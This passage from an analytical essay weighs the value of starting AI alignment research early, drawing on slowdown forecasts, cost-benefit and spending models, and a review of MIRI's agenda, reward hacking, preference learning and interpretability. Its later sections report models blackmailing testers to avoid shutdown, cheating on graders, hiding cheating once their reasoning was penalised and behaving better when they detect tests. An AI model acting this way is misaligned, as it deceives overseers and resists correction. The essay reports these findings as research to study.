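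In September 2026 Amodei called for an extra year or two. On Ord's forecast, two extra years would raise the chance of finishing in time from 50% to 57% for a twelve-year project, and from 79% to 90% for a five-year project. Two extra years would therefore help a lot, particularly for research that is closer to completion.

Companies' pauses so far have been much shorter. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Two weeks adds little more than a tenth of a percentage point to the twelve-year project's chance, and only if the company doesn't catch up afterwards and its competitors don't use the time to get ahead. These pauses may have helped fix particular faults, but they hardly affect T.

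A slowdown can also help in cases where an earlier start can't. In the earlier example, ten years of experiments had to wait for suitable systems in year 22, so the research finished two years after dangerous AI arrived, no matter how early the theory began. A two-year pause after year 22 would let the research finish just in time. The same pause in year 5 wouldn't help, because it would delay the suitable systems as much as the dangerous ones.

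This seems to favour pausing as late as possible, but a late pause is the hardest to keep up. Soares doubted in 2022 that people would have much time once they were close to building powerful AI. He thought several groups would probably make the same discoveries at about the same time, thieves could steal the systems, and excited developers would persuade themselves it was fine to go on.

### MIRI's change of strategy

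MIRI has worked on alignment since about 2003, longer than almost anyone, and now puts most of its hope in a slowdown. In its strategy update, MIRI said alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Soares had already written in 2020 that the research effort MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median forecast put AGI nine years away.

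MIRI wants an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until people understand it far better. If governments won't agree to that yet, it wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI describes the halt it hopes for as lasting "a very long time". MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that an extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely unless governments suspend the most advanced AI research.

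MIRI kept doing research, and not everyone there liked the change. A colleague named Lisa added a note to the strategy update saying that research was what MIRI did best. She thought safety standards based on solid experiments would influence officials and AI companies more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

The change follows from MIRI's estimates. If the research takes several decades (D) and about nine years are left (T), neither hiring more researchers nor starting earlier can make up the difference, and only a very long halt would give researchers enough time. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and think people should first find ways to make themselves smarter, then have those smarter people work on alignment. Someone who accepts MIRI's forecast for AGI but expects the research to take ten years could reasonably ask for a two-year halt instead.

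Adding people may also do little to speed up efforts to slow AI down. In *Ways to buy time*, Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen (2022) recommended that more alignment researchers switch from technical research to efforts such as persuading AI developers of the danger and demonstrating failures. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, replied that many of these efforts would do harm if done badly. He had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on AI risk, and he thought all but two gave clearly flawed arguments. He thought the other suggestions were good, but that safety teams inside AI companies were best placed to carry them out.

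Shah was judging the arguments by his own standards, and a politician may need a different kind of argument than a DeepMind researcher does. But his objection is a reason not to assume that anyone who can't do alignment research can gain time for those who can.

### Objections to a slowdown

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) thinks people in AI safety dismissed a slowdown too easily. They were willing to try to design a safe superintelligence but thought it hopelessly ambitious to get people to agree not to build a dangerous one. She points out that the world often holds back valuable technology, including human cloning and nuclear energy. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year.

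The usual objection to a slowdown is that careful developers would slow down first and leave the lead to reckless ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how careful countries could also lower their safety standards to keep up, if the countries that take the most shortcuts on safety grow fastest.

Grace replies that this assumes everyone wants to win the race. People everywhere avoid eating sand without a treaty, because eating it does nobody any good. Likewise, if developers knew that a certain kind of AI would kill them, they would have no reason to build it first. But they may not know. A developer who thinks there's a 90% chance that the AI is safe, or who was convinced by a mistaken study, may still want to race.

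Another objection on Grace's list is that slowing down is futile because everyone will die a few years later anyway. A two-year slowdown would be too short if alignment needs fifty more years, but long enough if the research would otherwise finish a year late. Grace complains that people tend to treat a temporary slowdown as if it lasted no time at all.

Her list also includes the argument that safety work is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, so developers should hurry to that point and then stop. This amounts to a late pause, so it has the same advantages and raises the same doubt about whether anyone will stop.

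AI might make it easier for countries to agree to slow down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two countries could let AI negotiators see their secrets, work out a deal, and then forget everything except the deal. Carlsmith adds that even if automated researchers couldn't solve alignment, they could help produce evidence of danger that would give governments a reason to slow down. But both ideas depend on people trusting AI before anyone has solved alignment, the problem a slowdown would give them more time to work on.

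### How long would be worth waiting?

A slowdown also delays the benefits of AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper, Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will eventually kill the patient if untreated. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if it cured disease and ageing. Launching immediately then gives them more expected years of life than never launching it if

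(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of catastrophe below about 97%.

It is more useful to ask how long to wait while researchers make the launch safer. Waiting another year is worth it, roughly, if the risk falls by more than the share of people who die because of the delay. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people die each year. At a 50% risk, a launch would save half of them on average, so a year's delay loses about 1.25% of people. If researchers can cut the risk by a tenth each year, the first year lowers it by 5 percentage points, so waiting that year is clearly worth it. The table gives some of Bostrom's results for the best wait.

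| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | If the risk is 20% now | If it is 50% now | If it is 95% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The wait is short if progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low. It can also be short if progress is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19%.

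Many people would find a 19% risk of killing everyone unacceptable, and that figure depends on Bostrom's choice to leave out future generations. He says that including them would mean considering other factors, and leaves that analysis for later. The results also change if people care less about years in the distant future. A discount rate of 3% a year raises the best wait from zero to 29 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. Bostrom thinks that developers should often move quickly until they can build AGI, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

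His model can also be used to estimate how many people would die during the delay caused by a late start. If alignment researchers had begun five years earlier and cut the risk by a tenth each year, a 50% risk would be about 30% now, and the best wait would be 4.4 years instead of 9.4. A slowdown can make up for those five years of research, but about 310 million people would die in the meantime, many of whom a successful superintelligence might have saved. If Ord was right that early research is worth less than a tenth as much as later research, starting five years earlier would have shortened the wait by six months at most, and the number of deaths during the delay would be closer to 30 million.

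## Is an early start worth its cost?

Starting alignment research earlier takes money and people away from other work, so an early start can help and still not be worth it. The usual way to decide is to multiply the loss the research might prevent by how much it reduces the probability of that loss, then compare the result with what the same people and money would achieve elsewhere.

### One programme, now or in five years

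Suppose a donor wants to fund a ten-year programme that costs $1 billion, and can start it now or in five years. On Ord's forecast, starting now raises its chance of finishing in time by 12 percentage points. This helps only if misaligned AI would otherwise cause a catastrophe, and only if this programme turns out to make the difference. If the first has a 5% chance and the second a 1 in 1,000 chance, the early start lowers the risk of catastrophe by

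0.12 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000006

or six in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive today, the early start saves about 49,000 lives on average.

The programme costs $1 billion either way, so the early start costs only what the money would have earned in the meantime. At 5% a year, waiting five years would leave the donor with an extra $276 million. If a very good health charity can save a life for $5,000, that money would save about 55,000 people, slightly more than the early start would save.

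A government would probably reach a different conclusion, because it usually pays far more to save a life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) writes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Six in a million of 340 million Americans is about 2,000 people. At that value, their lives are worth $20 billion, more than 70 times the cost of starting early.

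The donor's answer could also change easily. The table varies one input at a time, and the early start is the better choice if it saves more than 55,000 lives.

| Input | Low guess | Lives saved | High guess | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of starting five years earlier | 3 points (a thirty-year programme) | 12,000 | 22 points (a five-year programme) | 90,000 |
| Chance of catastrophe without the research | 1% | 10,000 | 50% | 490,000 |
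| Chance that this programme makes the difference | 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 1 in 100 | 490,000 |

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the result, so the input people know least about matters most. That is the third, for which reasonable guesses might differ by a factor of a thousand. People argue much more about when AI will arrive, which affects only the first input.

The example also treats salaries as the full cost of the researchers. The work a researcher would otherwise have done is probably worth more than their salary if it was developing vaccines, but may be worth less if it was designing online adverts.

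Jones compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States in effect spent about 4% of its GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next twenty years, this comes to about 5% of GDP a year. In most of the cases Jones tried in a fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk made sense, even with no weight given to future generations.

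The 5% figure is the most it would be worth spending, as a share of GDP, to remove the whole 1% risk. If the money removed only a tenth of that risk, spending more than 0.5% of GDP wouldn't be worth it. Jones says the answer depends on how effective the spending is, which the donor doesn't know.

### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a probability as small as six in a million by an enormous loss. They compare such arguments to Pascal's Wager, in which a small chance of hell is supposed to outweigh everything else. The absurd threats that worried Alexander work the same way.

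But the 5% risk of catastrophe in the example isn't tiny, even though one programme would reduce it by only a tiny amount. The same is true of most safety measures. Wearing a seat belt on a short drive lowers a person's risk of death by far less than six in a million. If Americans paid for the early start, each would pay 81 cents for added safety worth $60, valuing a life at $10 million.

The objection is much stronger against arguments that count everyone who might ever live. If there could be ten quadrillion future people, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth 10,000 lives. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from one a million times smaller, so a calculation like this can justify almost any project.

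In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on counting future generations. They think an argument that relies on future generations goes too far, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, and democratic governments can't base policy on such an argument. In their view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

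### The boxing match

In 2015, Alexander complained that Floyd Mayweather had earned ten times more from one fight than anyone had ever spent on AI risk. He was answering people who thought it inefficient even to look into the problem. The comparison is a good answer to them because it shows that there is enough money to fund some research.

However, a comparison of totals doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve. Another dollar for perpetual motion machines would be wasted even though people spend almost nothing on them, and one more vaccine dose can still save a child after governments have spent enormous sums on vaccination. Alexander knew that the joke wasn't enough. He also wanted to claim that AI risk mattered as much as curing diseases or detecting asteroids, and he accepted that this required him to argue that progress was possible so early.

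The comparison between spending on AI risk and Mayweather's pay soon went out of date. Cook and Corlouer (2022) roughly estimated in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* that total spending on AI risk had reached about $365 million by October 2022, probably more than Mayweather got for the fight. Passing that amount did not make further spending a bad use of money.

If the first people to work on a problem make the easiest improvements, each extra researcher achieves more when few others have worked on it. The best argument for an early start as a hedge depends on this.

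### Early work as a hedge

In a note to his 2014 essay, Ord makes the hedging argument that each extra person-year counts for more if AI comes before many people have worked on alignment. He calls this a major additional reason to do some specific research early. Cotton-Barratt (2015) points out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that many people will have the chance to prepare for AI that arrives in fifty years, but only those working now can prepare for AI that arrives in five.

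Under Cotton-Barratt's rule for problems of unknown difficulty, every doubling of the total work is equally useful. The value of one extra person-year is therefore proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work people do before AI arrives.

Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving after 100 person-years of work, a 40% chance after 1,000 and a 50% chance after 10,000.

| Total work when AGI arrives | Chance | Value of an extra person-year | Chance × value | Share of the total |
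|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 person-years | 10% | 1/100 | 0.00100 | 69% |
| 1,000 person-years | 40% | 1/1,000 | 0.00040 | 28% |
| 10,000 person-years | 50% | 1/10,000 | 0.00005 | 3% |

The least likely case accounts for 69% of the value of a person-year of research done now. Someone who waits until that case has passed keeps only the other 31%, so their work would have to be 3.2 times as useful as it is today to make up for the delay. If Ord was right in 2014 that later research was worth more than ten times as much, it was still better to wait.

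Cotton-Barratt warned that this result depends heavily on the rule about doublings. If the value of an extra person-year falls with the square root of the total instead, the early case supplies only 36% of the value. And if 100 person-years couldn't be enough to solve the problem, an extra one achieves nothing in the early case, and nearly 90% of the value comes from the middle case. The hedge therefore makes most sense to people who think a small effort has some chance of succeeding.

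Cotton-Barratt also collected guesses from his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years ("later"). The median guesses were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that research done now would be 1.5 times as relevant if AI came soon, and that people would do ten times as much work in total if it came later. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these guesses, work aimed at AI that comes soon was about three times as valuable as work aimed at AI that comes later.

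A second model reversed this result by assuming that work attracts more work, so that someone who raises the total by 1% today has still raised it by 1% decades later. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, and the median guess was that the problem of later AI had received three times as much. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work aimed at later AI about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models.

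The guesses also varied widely. Using the lowest guess for every input of the first model gives 0.12 instead of 3.3, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt leaned slightly towards more work on preparing for early AI, partly because he expected people to avoid it for a bad reason, which is that they would probably look silly after spending twenty years preparing for something with, say, a 1% chance of happening.

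Ord now gives about a 62% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, so early AI is no longer the unlikely case. People who hedge today are therefore mostly preparing for AI that arrives in the next few years. For example, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concentrates on safety measures that developers can add to their current work, and leaves out more foundational research, because very capable AI might arrive before 2030.

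Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from January 2026, questions whether this kind of hedging has gone too far. One of its points is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is better. Two researchers estimated that a future without a takeover would be roughly 30% to 50% more valuable if AI fully automates AI research in 2035 than if it does so in 2027, mainly because a very fast change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. In the example above, giving the early case a third less weight lowers its share from 69% to 60%, so this consideration alone doesn't defeat the hedge. (The researchers also say that they might have ranked the dates differently if they had made the estimates on another day.)

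Their advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers who can start immediately should concentrate on early AI. Funders should think more about 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years.

### How fast to spend the money

Cook and Corlouer built their model in 2022 to find out how fast funders should spend. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, then invests the rest. Research and influence add up to "preparedness". The chance that AGI goes well rises slowly with preparedness at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

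A computer searches for the spending schedule that does best across all the years in which AGI might arrive. Each year contributes

chance that AGI arrives that year × chance that it goes well × discount

The discount factor falls by 2% a year to allow for other disasters that could make the work useless. Cook also guessed that the funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research. Existing research loses about 3% of its value every year, and influence loses half its value in less than three years.

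The table gives the approximate share of the money that the funder should spend each year until 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time. The choice of spending schedule mattered most if AGI was near. With a problem of medium difficulty and a median AGI date of 2030, the best schedule did at least 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year. With a hard problem and a median date of 2050, it did only about 2% better.

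The higher rates depend on knowing the model's inputs, of which there are around 40. Cook wrote that he thought about his guess for each input for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer. When he let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best steady rate was only 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterward. The model also leaves out research that other people pay for, which he and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness.

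A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), estimated how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken timeline. A funder who was almost certain of medium timelines and then correctly switched to short ones could improve the result by 40% by changing the spending plan. Correctly switching from short to medium timelines improved it by 20%. In this model, overestimating the time left is therefore worse than underestimating it.

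More recent models address how AI companies should use their computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company during the 18 months in which its AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. The company starts with 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 45% on serving customers and 5% on safety research. Its safety findings make every later AI less dangerous, so a month of safety research is worth more at the beginning than at the end. In the model, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

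The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and nobody has measured how much a month of research reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works out what happens if people misjudge this. Its example sets a limit on the monthly risk and allows the company 30 months. To stay under the limit, safety research has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous, which takes nearly six halvings. At the assumed rate, this would take about 17 months even if the company used all its computing power for safety. If the research is only half as productive, it takes 34 months, and no plan can meet both the limit and the deadline. As in the donor's problem, the answer depends on how productive the research is, which nobody knows.

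### Money that would grow if saved

A donor might prefer to invest the money and give more later. In the hedging example, a saved person-year has to grow into 3.2 person-years to make up for missing the early case. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year. Growing that much would take about twelve years at 10% and about five years at 25%. A donor who expects 25% growth might therefore do better to wait, if the growth continues and the later money can still buy useful work.

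Other donors' money may grow too, which would make each saved dollar less important. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025), Kaufman imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now or half each year. The second $100,000 would add 9% to this year's funding but only 1% to next year's. Kaufman thinks giving it all now is better, particularly if it prepares the charity to use the larger sum well.

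Money also can't buy everything at short notice. *we need unhobbled donors* points out that new organisations need years to earn the trust of officials and AI companies, and that it will become harder to train new people in time for them to contribute. If so, $3 million in 2031 may achieve less than $1 million does now.

Savings can also disappear. Cook and Corlouer started from an estimate that donors connected with effective altruism had about $32 billion, more than half of it Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

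Shares in AI companies are a harder case, because they will probably rise most if AI advances quickly, which is when alignment researchers would most need the money. But a donor who sells at that point may have little time left to put the money to use. A commenter on *reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* argues that donors who wait will learn more, but only when there is much less time to start new projects. Another commenter half hopes that some shareholders wait, because they might fund the wrong projects.

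### Projects that take years to pay off

The risk of finishing too late reduces the value of a long project less than many people assume. With a one-in-five chance of being too late, the five-year book project in Ord's Forethought essay keeps about 80% of the value it would have if it didn't matter when AI arrived. To beat a quick project that uses the same resources, it has to do more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much good when it finishes in time.

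Under Ord's forecast, a ten-year project has to do about 1.75 times as much good. Under Kokotajlo's, even a five-year project has to do about 2.3 times as much.

Ord points out that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI. Some long projects also keep growing. In 2009 he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can to encourage people to donate much more of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

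Another adjustment is needed besides the 80%, because Ord says direct work is worth more while few people do it. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late. A student who could do useful experiments this year should therefore compare them with a doctorate, and they may be the better choice even if there is time to finish the doctorate.

### Alignment work that speeds up AI

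An early start uses people and money that could have done other work. Alignment research may also bring dangerous AI closer by making AI more useful. The usual example is training on human feedback, which alignment researchers helped develop and which made chatbots much easier to sell. Cook and Corlouer assumed that alignment research had no effect on when AGI would arrive.

Bringing dangerous AI forward even slightly can outweigh the benefit of a single programme. Suppose the rest of the field needs another twelve years. On Ord's forecast, two extra years would raise its chance of finishing in time by 7 percentage points, so each extra day adds about 0.01 points. The donor's early start adds 12 points to the programme's own chance of finishing in time, but the programme makes the difference only one time in a thousand, so the gain is 0.012 points. If the programme brings dangerous AI forward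 by little more than a day, it does as much harm as good.

A billion-dollar programme could plausibly move the date by a day if its results help companies build better products. It is much less likely to if it studies a danger that customers never notice. The side effect is a reason to choose early projects carefully, and perhaps to postpone those that would help AI companies most.

A related problem, according to *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, is that companies may respond to useful safety work by doing less of their own. For example, if outside researchers stop a chatbot from insulting customers, the company can move its own staff from that job to building a more capable model. The post says this applies much less to work aimed specifically at existential risk. It also says safety work inside AI companies is still useful, because somebody there has to care whether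 a fix removes a problem or only hides it.

A donor who can't tell whether a project would bring AI forward by an hour or a month should probably choose research with little commercial use. But companies will also have less reason to adopt the results.

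## What has the research begun early turned out to be worth?

Whether starting early is worthwhile depends on how productive early research is, and calculations so far have relied on guesses about that. But people have now worked on alignment for more than twenty years, so we can check what the early researchers assumed about future AI and whether anyone uses their results.

### MIRI's mathematics

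Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky then looked into the problem, decided he had been completely wrong, and turned the organisation towards alignment around 2003. This is an example of what Ord later called course setting, and MIRI lost very little by changing direction because it did so early.

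Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, laid out the best-known early research plan. Its six topics were mostly about how an ideal agent would reason, and it aimed to have the theory ready before anyone built the system. They compared this to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a move doesn't follow from the position the way one step of a sum follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could search a tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who know about it can tell what their shortcuts are supposed to approximate.

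One of the six topics was decision theory. Suppose a program plays a game against an exact copy of itself, and each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the program uses ordinary causal reasoning, it treats the copy's move as fixed and defects. But the copy always makes the same move, so both would do better if the program cooperated. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that gets such cases right, because real agents will also deal with others who can predict them.

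MIRI's researchers thought this work would be useful whether smarter-than-human AI came in ten years or a hundred. It suits an AI whose designers can write down how it reasons, but companies train today's models on huge amounts of data without knowing in detail how the models work. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted at the time that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and expected safety and capability to develop together. The commenter had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

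The commenter's view has held up fairly well. The mathematics produced real results, including a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, but AI companies don't appear to use these results to train or test their models.

The plan was better at identifying problems, such as the "shutdown problem" of designing an agent that switches off when someone presses a button and doesn't try to cause or prevent the press. A decade later, when Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down, Leike's team stopped this with extra training data, without using the 2014 mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein would probably ask whether the training removed the motive or only the behaviour. They had warned that an agent penalised for deception might avoid only what its designers had defined as deception.

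### What MIRI thinks of its own work

When Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that its research had "largely failed", he was describing MIRI's 2017 project, not this agenda. The project's researchers hoped to find a new foundation for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. Soares didn't know whether the project failed because of how MIRI carried it out, because the subject is hard, or because the theory was wrong. He said it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

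This kind of early bet was expensive because it required a new way of building AI as well as a way of aligning it. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million on all its work in 2020. A very good health charity that saves a life for every $5,000 could have saved nearly 1,500 people with that money.

MIRI's judgement of its mathematics is less clear. Its 2024 strategy update says that the whole field, MIRI included, has made little progress compared with what is needed. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, called the mathematical work "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. He thought the failed push had also been the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing.

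A critic in the same thread quoted a review by Clara Collier, who wrote that Yudkowsky had been sceptical of neural networks for years and later admitted the mistake. Collier complained that he had reached the same conclusions about the danger even though AI had turned out completely different. Sabien answered that the type of AI never mattered to the argument, because any system powerful enough to do what people want would be very hard to make safe.

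Sabien's answer may justify the warning, but it doesn't justify the research. An argument that applies to every kind of AI can still hold if people build a different kind than expected, but a method designed for one kind usually won't work on another.

### Concrete problems and reward hacking

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They assumed that future AI would still be built with machine learning, and looked for problems that people could study in existing systems. Their running example was a cleaning robot, which might disable its vision if it were rewarded for seeing no mess. They called this reward hacking and listed it with four other problems, such as how to supervise a system when checking all its work is impractical.

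Reward hacking predates 2016. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned part of the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

The extreme version is wireheading, which Alexander described in a 2015 Slate Star Codex essay. In his example, an AI designed to cure cancer finds the module that records how much cancer it has cured and sets it to the largest number it can store. It then takes over the world's computers to store larger numbers. Alexander thought AIs didn't wirehead mainly because they lacked the ability. He guessed that even a human-level AI might not manage it, since he couldn't hack a robot's reward mechanism himself.

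By 2025 models well short of that level were cheating on their tests. In June METR reported that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to make programs run faster, sometimes tampered with the timer or found the grader's answer in memory and copied it. On one set of AI research tasks it cheated in about 30% of attempts. In 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks. The Hugging Face attack, in the same year, was apparently an attempt to learn how a test was scored.

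Alexander was right that systems trained to maximise a score would pursue the score itself. He was wrong about the timing, since he expected such systems to work very well at the human level and then suddenly go wrong above it. The behaviour has also been milder so far, in that models cheat on their tasks but none has tried to turn the world into computer memory. One likely reason is that training teaches a model the habits that earned rewards, which isn't the same as making reward its goal. A model that has learned to cheat may go on cheating even when nothing is scored.

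This favours Hanson's view that people would see concrete trouble while they could still study it. But OpenAI's researchers also reported in March 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. That is close to the treacherous turn Alexander feared, although people could still switch this model off.

The 2016 paper named and described the problem nine years before it became a serious nuisance in commercial models. It didn't offer a solution, and the 2026 results show that researchers still don't have one.

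### Learning what people prefer

Of all the early lines of work, learning from human preferences has had by far the largest practical effect. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind started from the observation that people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define it. (The idea of learning goals from people was older. Soares and Fallenstein called one early method, which infers goals from behaviour, a good start. Its inventors in 2000 were Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng.)

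The method of 2017 repeats three steps. A person watches two short clips of the AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. The AI then practises getting high scores. If the two clips score r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts

chance that the person prefers the first clip = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

The person should prefer the first clip 73% of the time if it scores one point more than the second, and 95% of the time if it scores three points more. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, so nobody had to write down what a backflip is. The comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time.

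The experiments also showed what could go wrong. One simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The AI had learned what people approve of, which is not always what they want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

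In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train its language models to follow instructions. People preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same kind of training.

Both those who think this was a success for early alignment research and those who think it was a disaster can cite that result. The models became better at doing what users intended, which also made them much easier to sell. In January 2023 Christiano defended the work, arguing that researchers had to get simple feedback working before they could study harder cases, such as tasks that people can't judge. He also thought companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. Critics answer that ChatGPT drew enormous amounts of money into AI and started a race between companies.

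If the method brought dangerous AI forward by six months, it increased the slack, T − D, only if it also saved more than six months of alignment research. Nobody has measured either effect. The case that it saved research time is strong if alignment continues to rely mostly on training models on human or AI judgements, as it does now, but weak if the method only hides problems that researchers will have to solve in some other way.

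### Looking inside neural networks

Researchers began work on interpretability without a product in mind. From about 2015, Olah and others at Google made pictures of what individual parts of image-recognition networks respond to. By 2020, Olah's team at OpenAI had traced how some of these parts work together. For example, one network recognised a car by combining a part that detected windows above with another that detected wheels below. The researchers were betting that future AI would still consist of neural networks and that similar parts would turn up in very different ones.

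The first half of the bet paid off completely. The second half did well enough for researchers to find recognisable concepts in language models.

The work has also appeared in system cards, the reports that companies publish about the abilities and risks of a new model. In September 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model often noticed when it was being tested. Researchers found internal signals linked to the thought that a situation was fake. When they suppressed these signals, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. Part of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on knowing that it was being tested. Researchers could not have established this just by reading its answers.

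Some researchers have still been disappointed. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave less priority to a popular method for finding concepts, after a much simpler technique was better at detecting harmful requests.

### How long the early work took to become useful

The table compares the four lines of work. The waiting times are approximate, because "useful" has no exact date.

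| Line of work | Began | What it assumed about future AI | Time until AI companies used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agenda | 2014 | Designers can describe how the AI reasons | No clear use after 12 years |
| Reward hacking as a research problem | 2016 | Machine learning systems that pursue a measured goal | About 9 years, as something to test for |
| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | People can recognise behaviour they can't define | About 5 years |
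| Interpretability | About 2015 | Neural networks with parts that people can understand | About 10 years, as one check among several |

The three lines of research that companies now use all dealt with neural networks, which had begun to beat other methods by 2012. This is fairly good evidence for the prediction that early work would be misdirected if people didn't know what the systems would look like. But it isn't evidence for waiting until the dangerous systems exist, because the researchers of 2015 to 2017 had seen nothing like ChatGPT and only needed to be studying the right general type of AI.

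MIRI also set out eight research areas for advanced machine learning systems (Taylor et al., 2016), many of which already interested other machine learning researchers. If MIRI had put most of its effort into these areas in 2017 rather than into a new foundation for AI, its record might look quite different.

A line of work started now would be ready between 2031 and 2036 if it also needs five to ten years to become useful. On Ord's forecast, it would have a 79% chance of being in time if ready in 2031 and a 57% chance if ready in 2036. These chances are probably optimistic, since the five-to-ten-year range comes from lines of work that succeeded.

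### People, institutions and credibility

Ord expected early work to be valuable mainly for what it made possible later. The number of researchers has grown. Stephen McAleese, who counted staff at known organisations, estimated about 300 technical AI safety researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, plus some 500 people in related work such as policy. All such counts depend on who qualifies, and they can change just because a company renames a team.

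That is a doubling in three years. In the earlier example based on Cotton-Barratt's rule, growth at this rate roughly doubled the chance of finishing before AI arrives, which no single research project could do. The real field may not keep growing that fast, and new researchers may be less useful than the first ones, but the example shows why Ord wanted people to recruit first.

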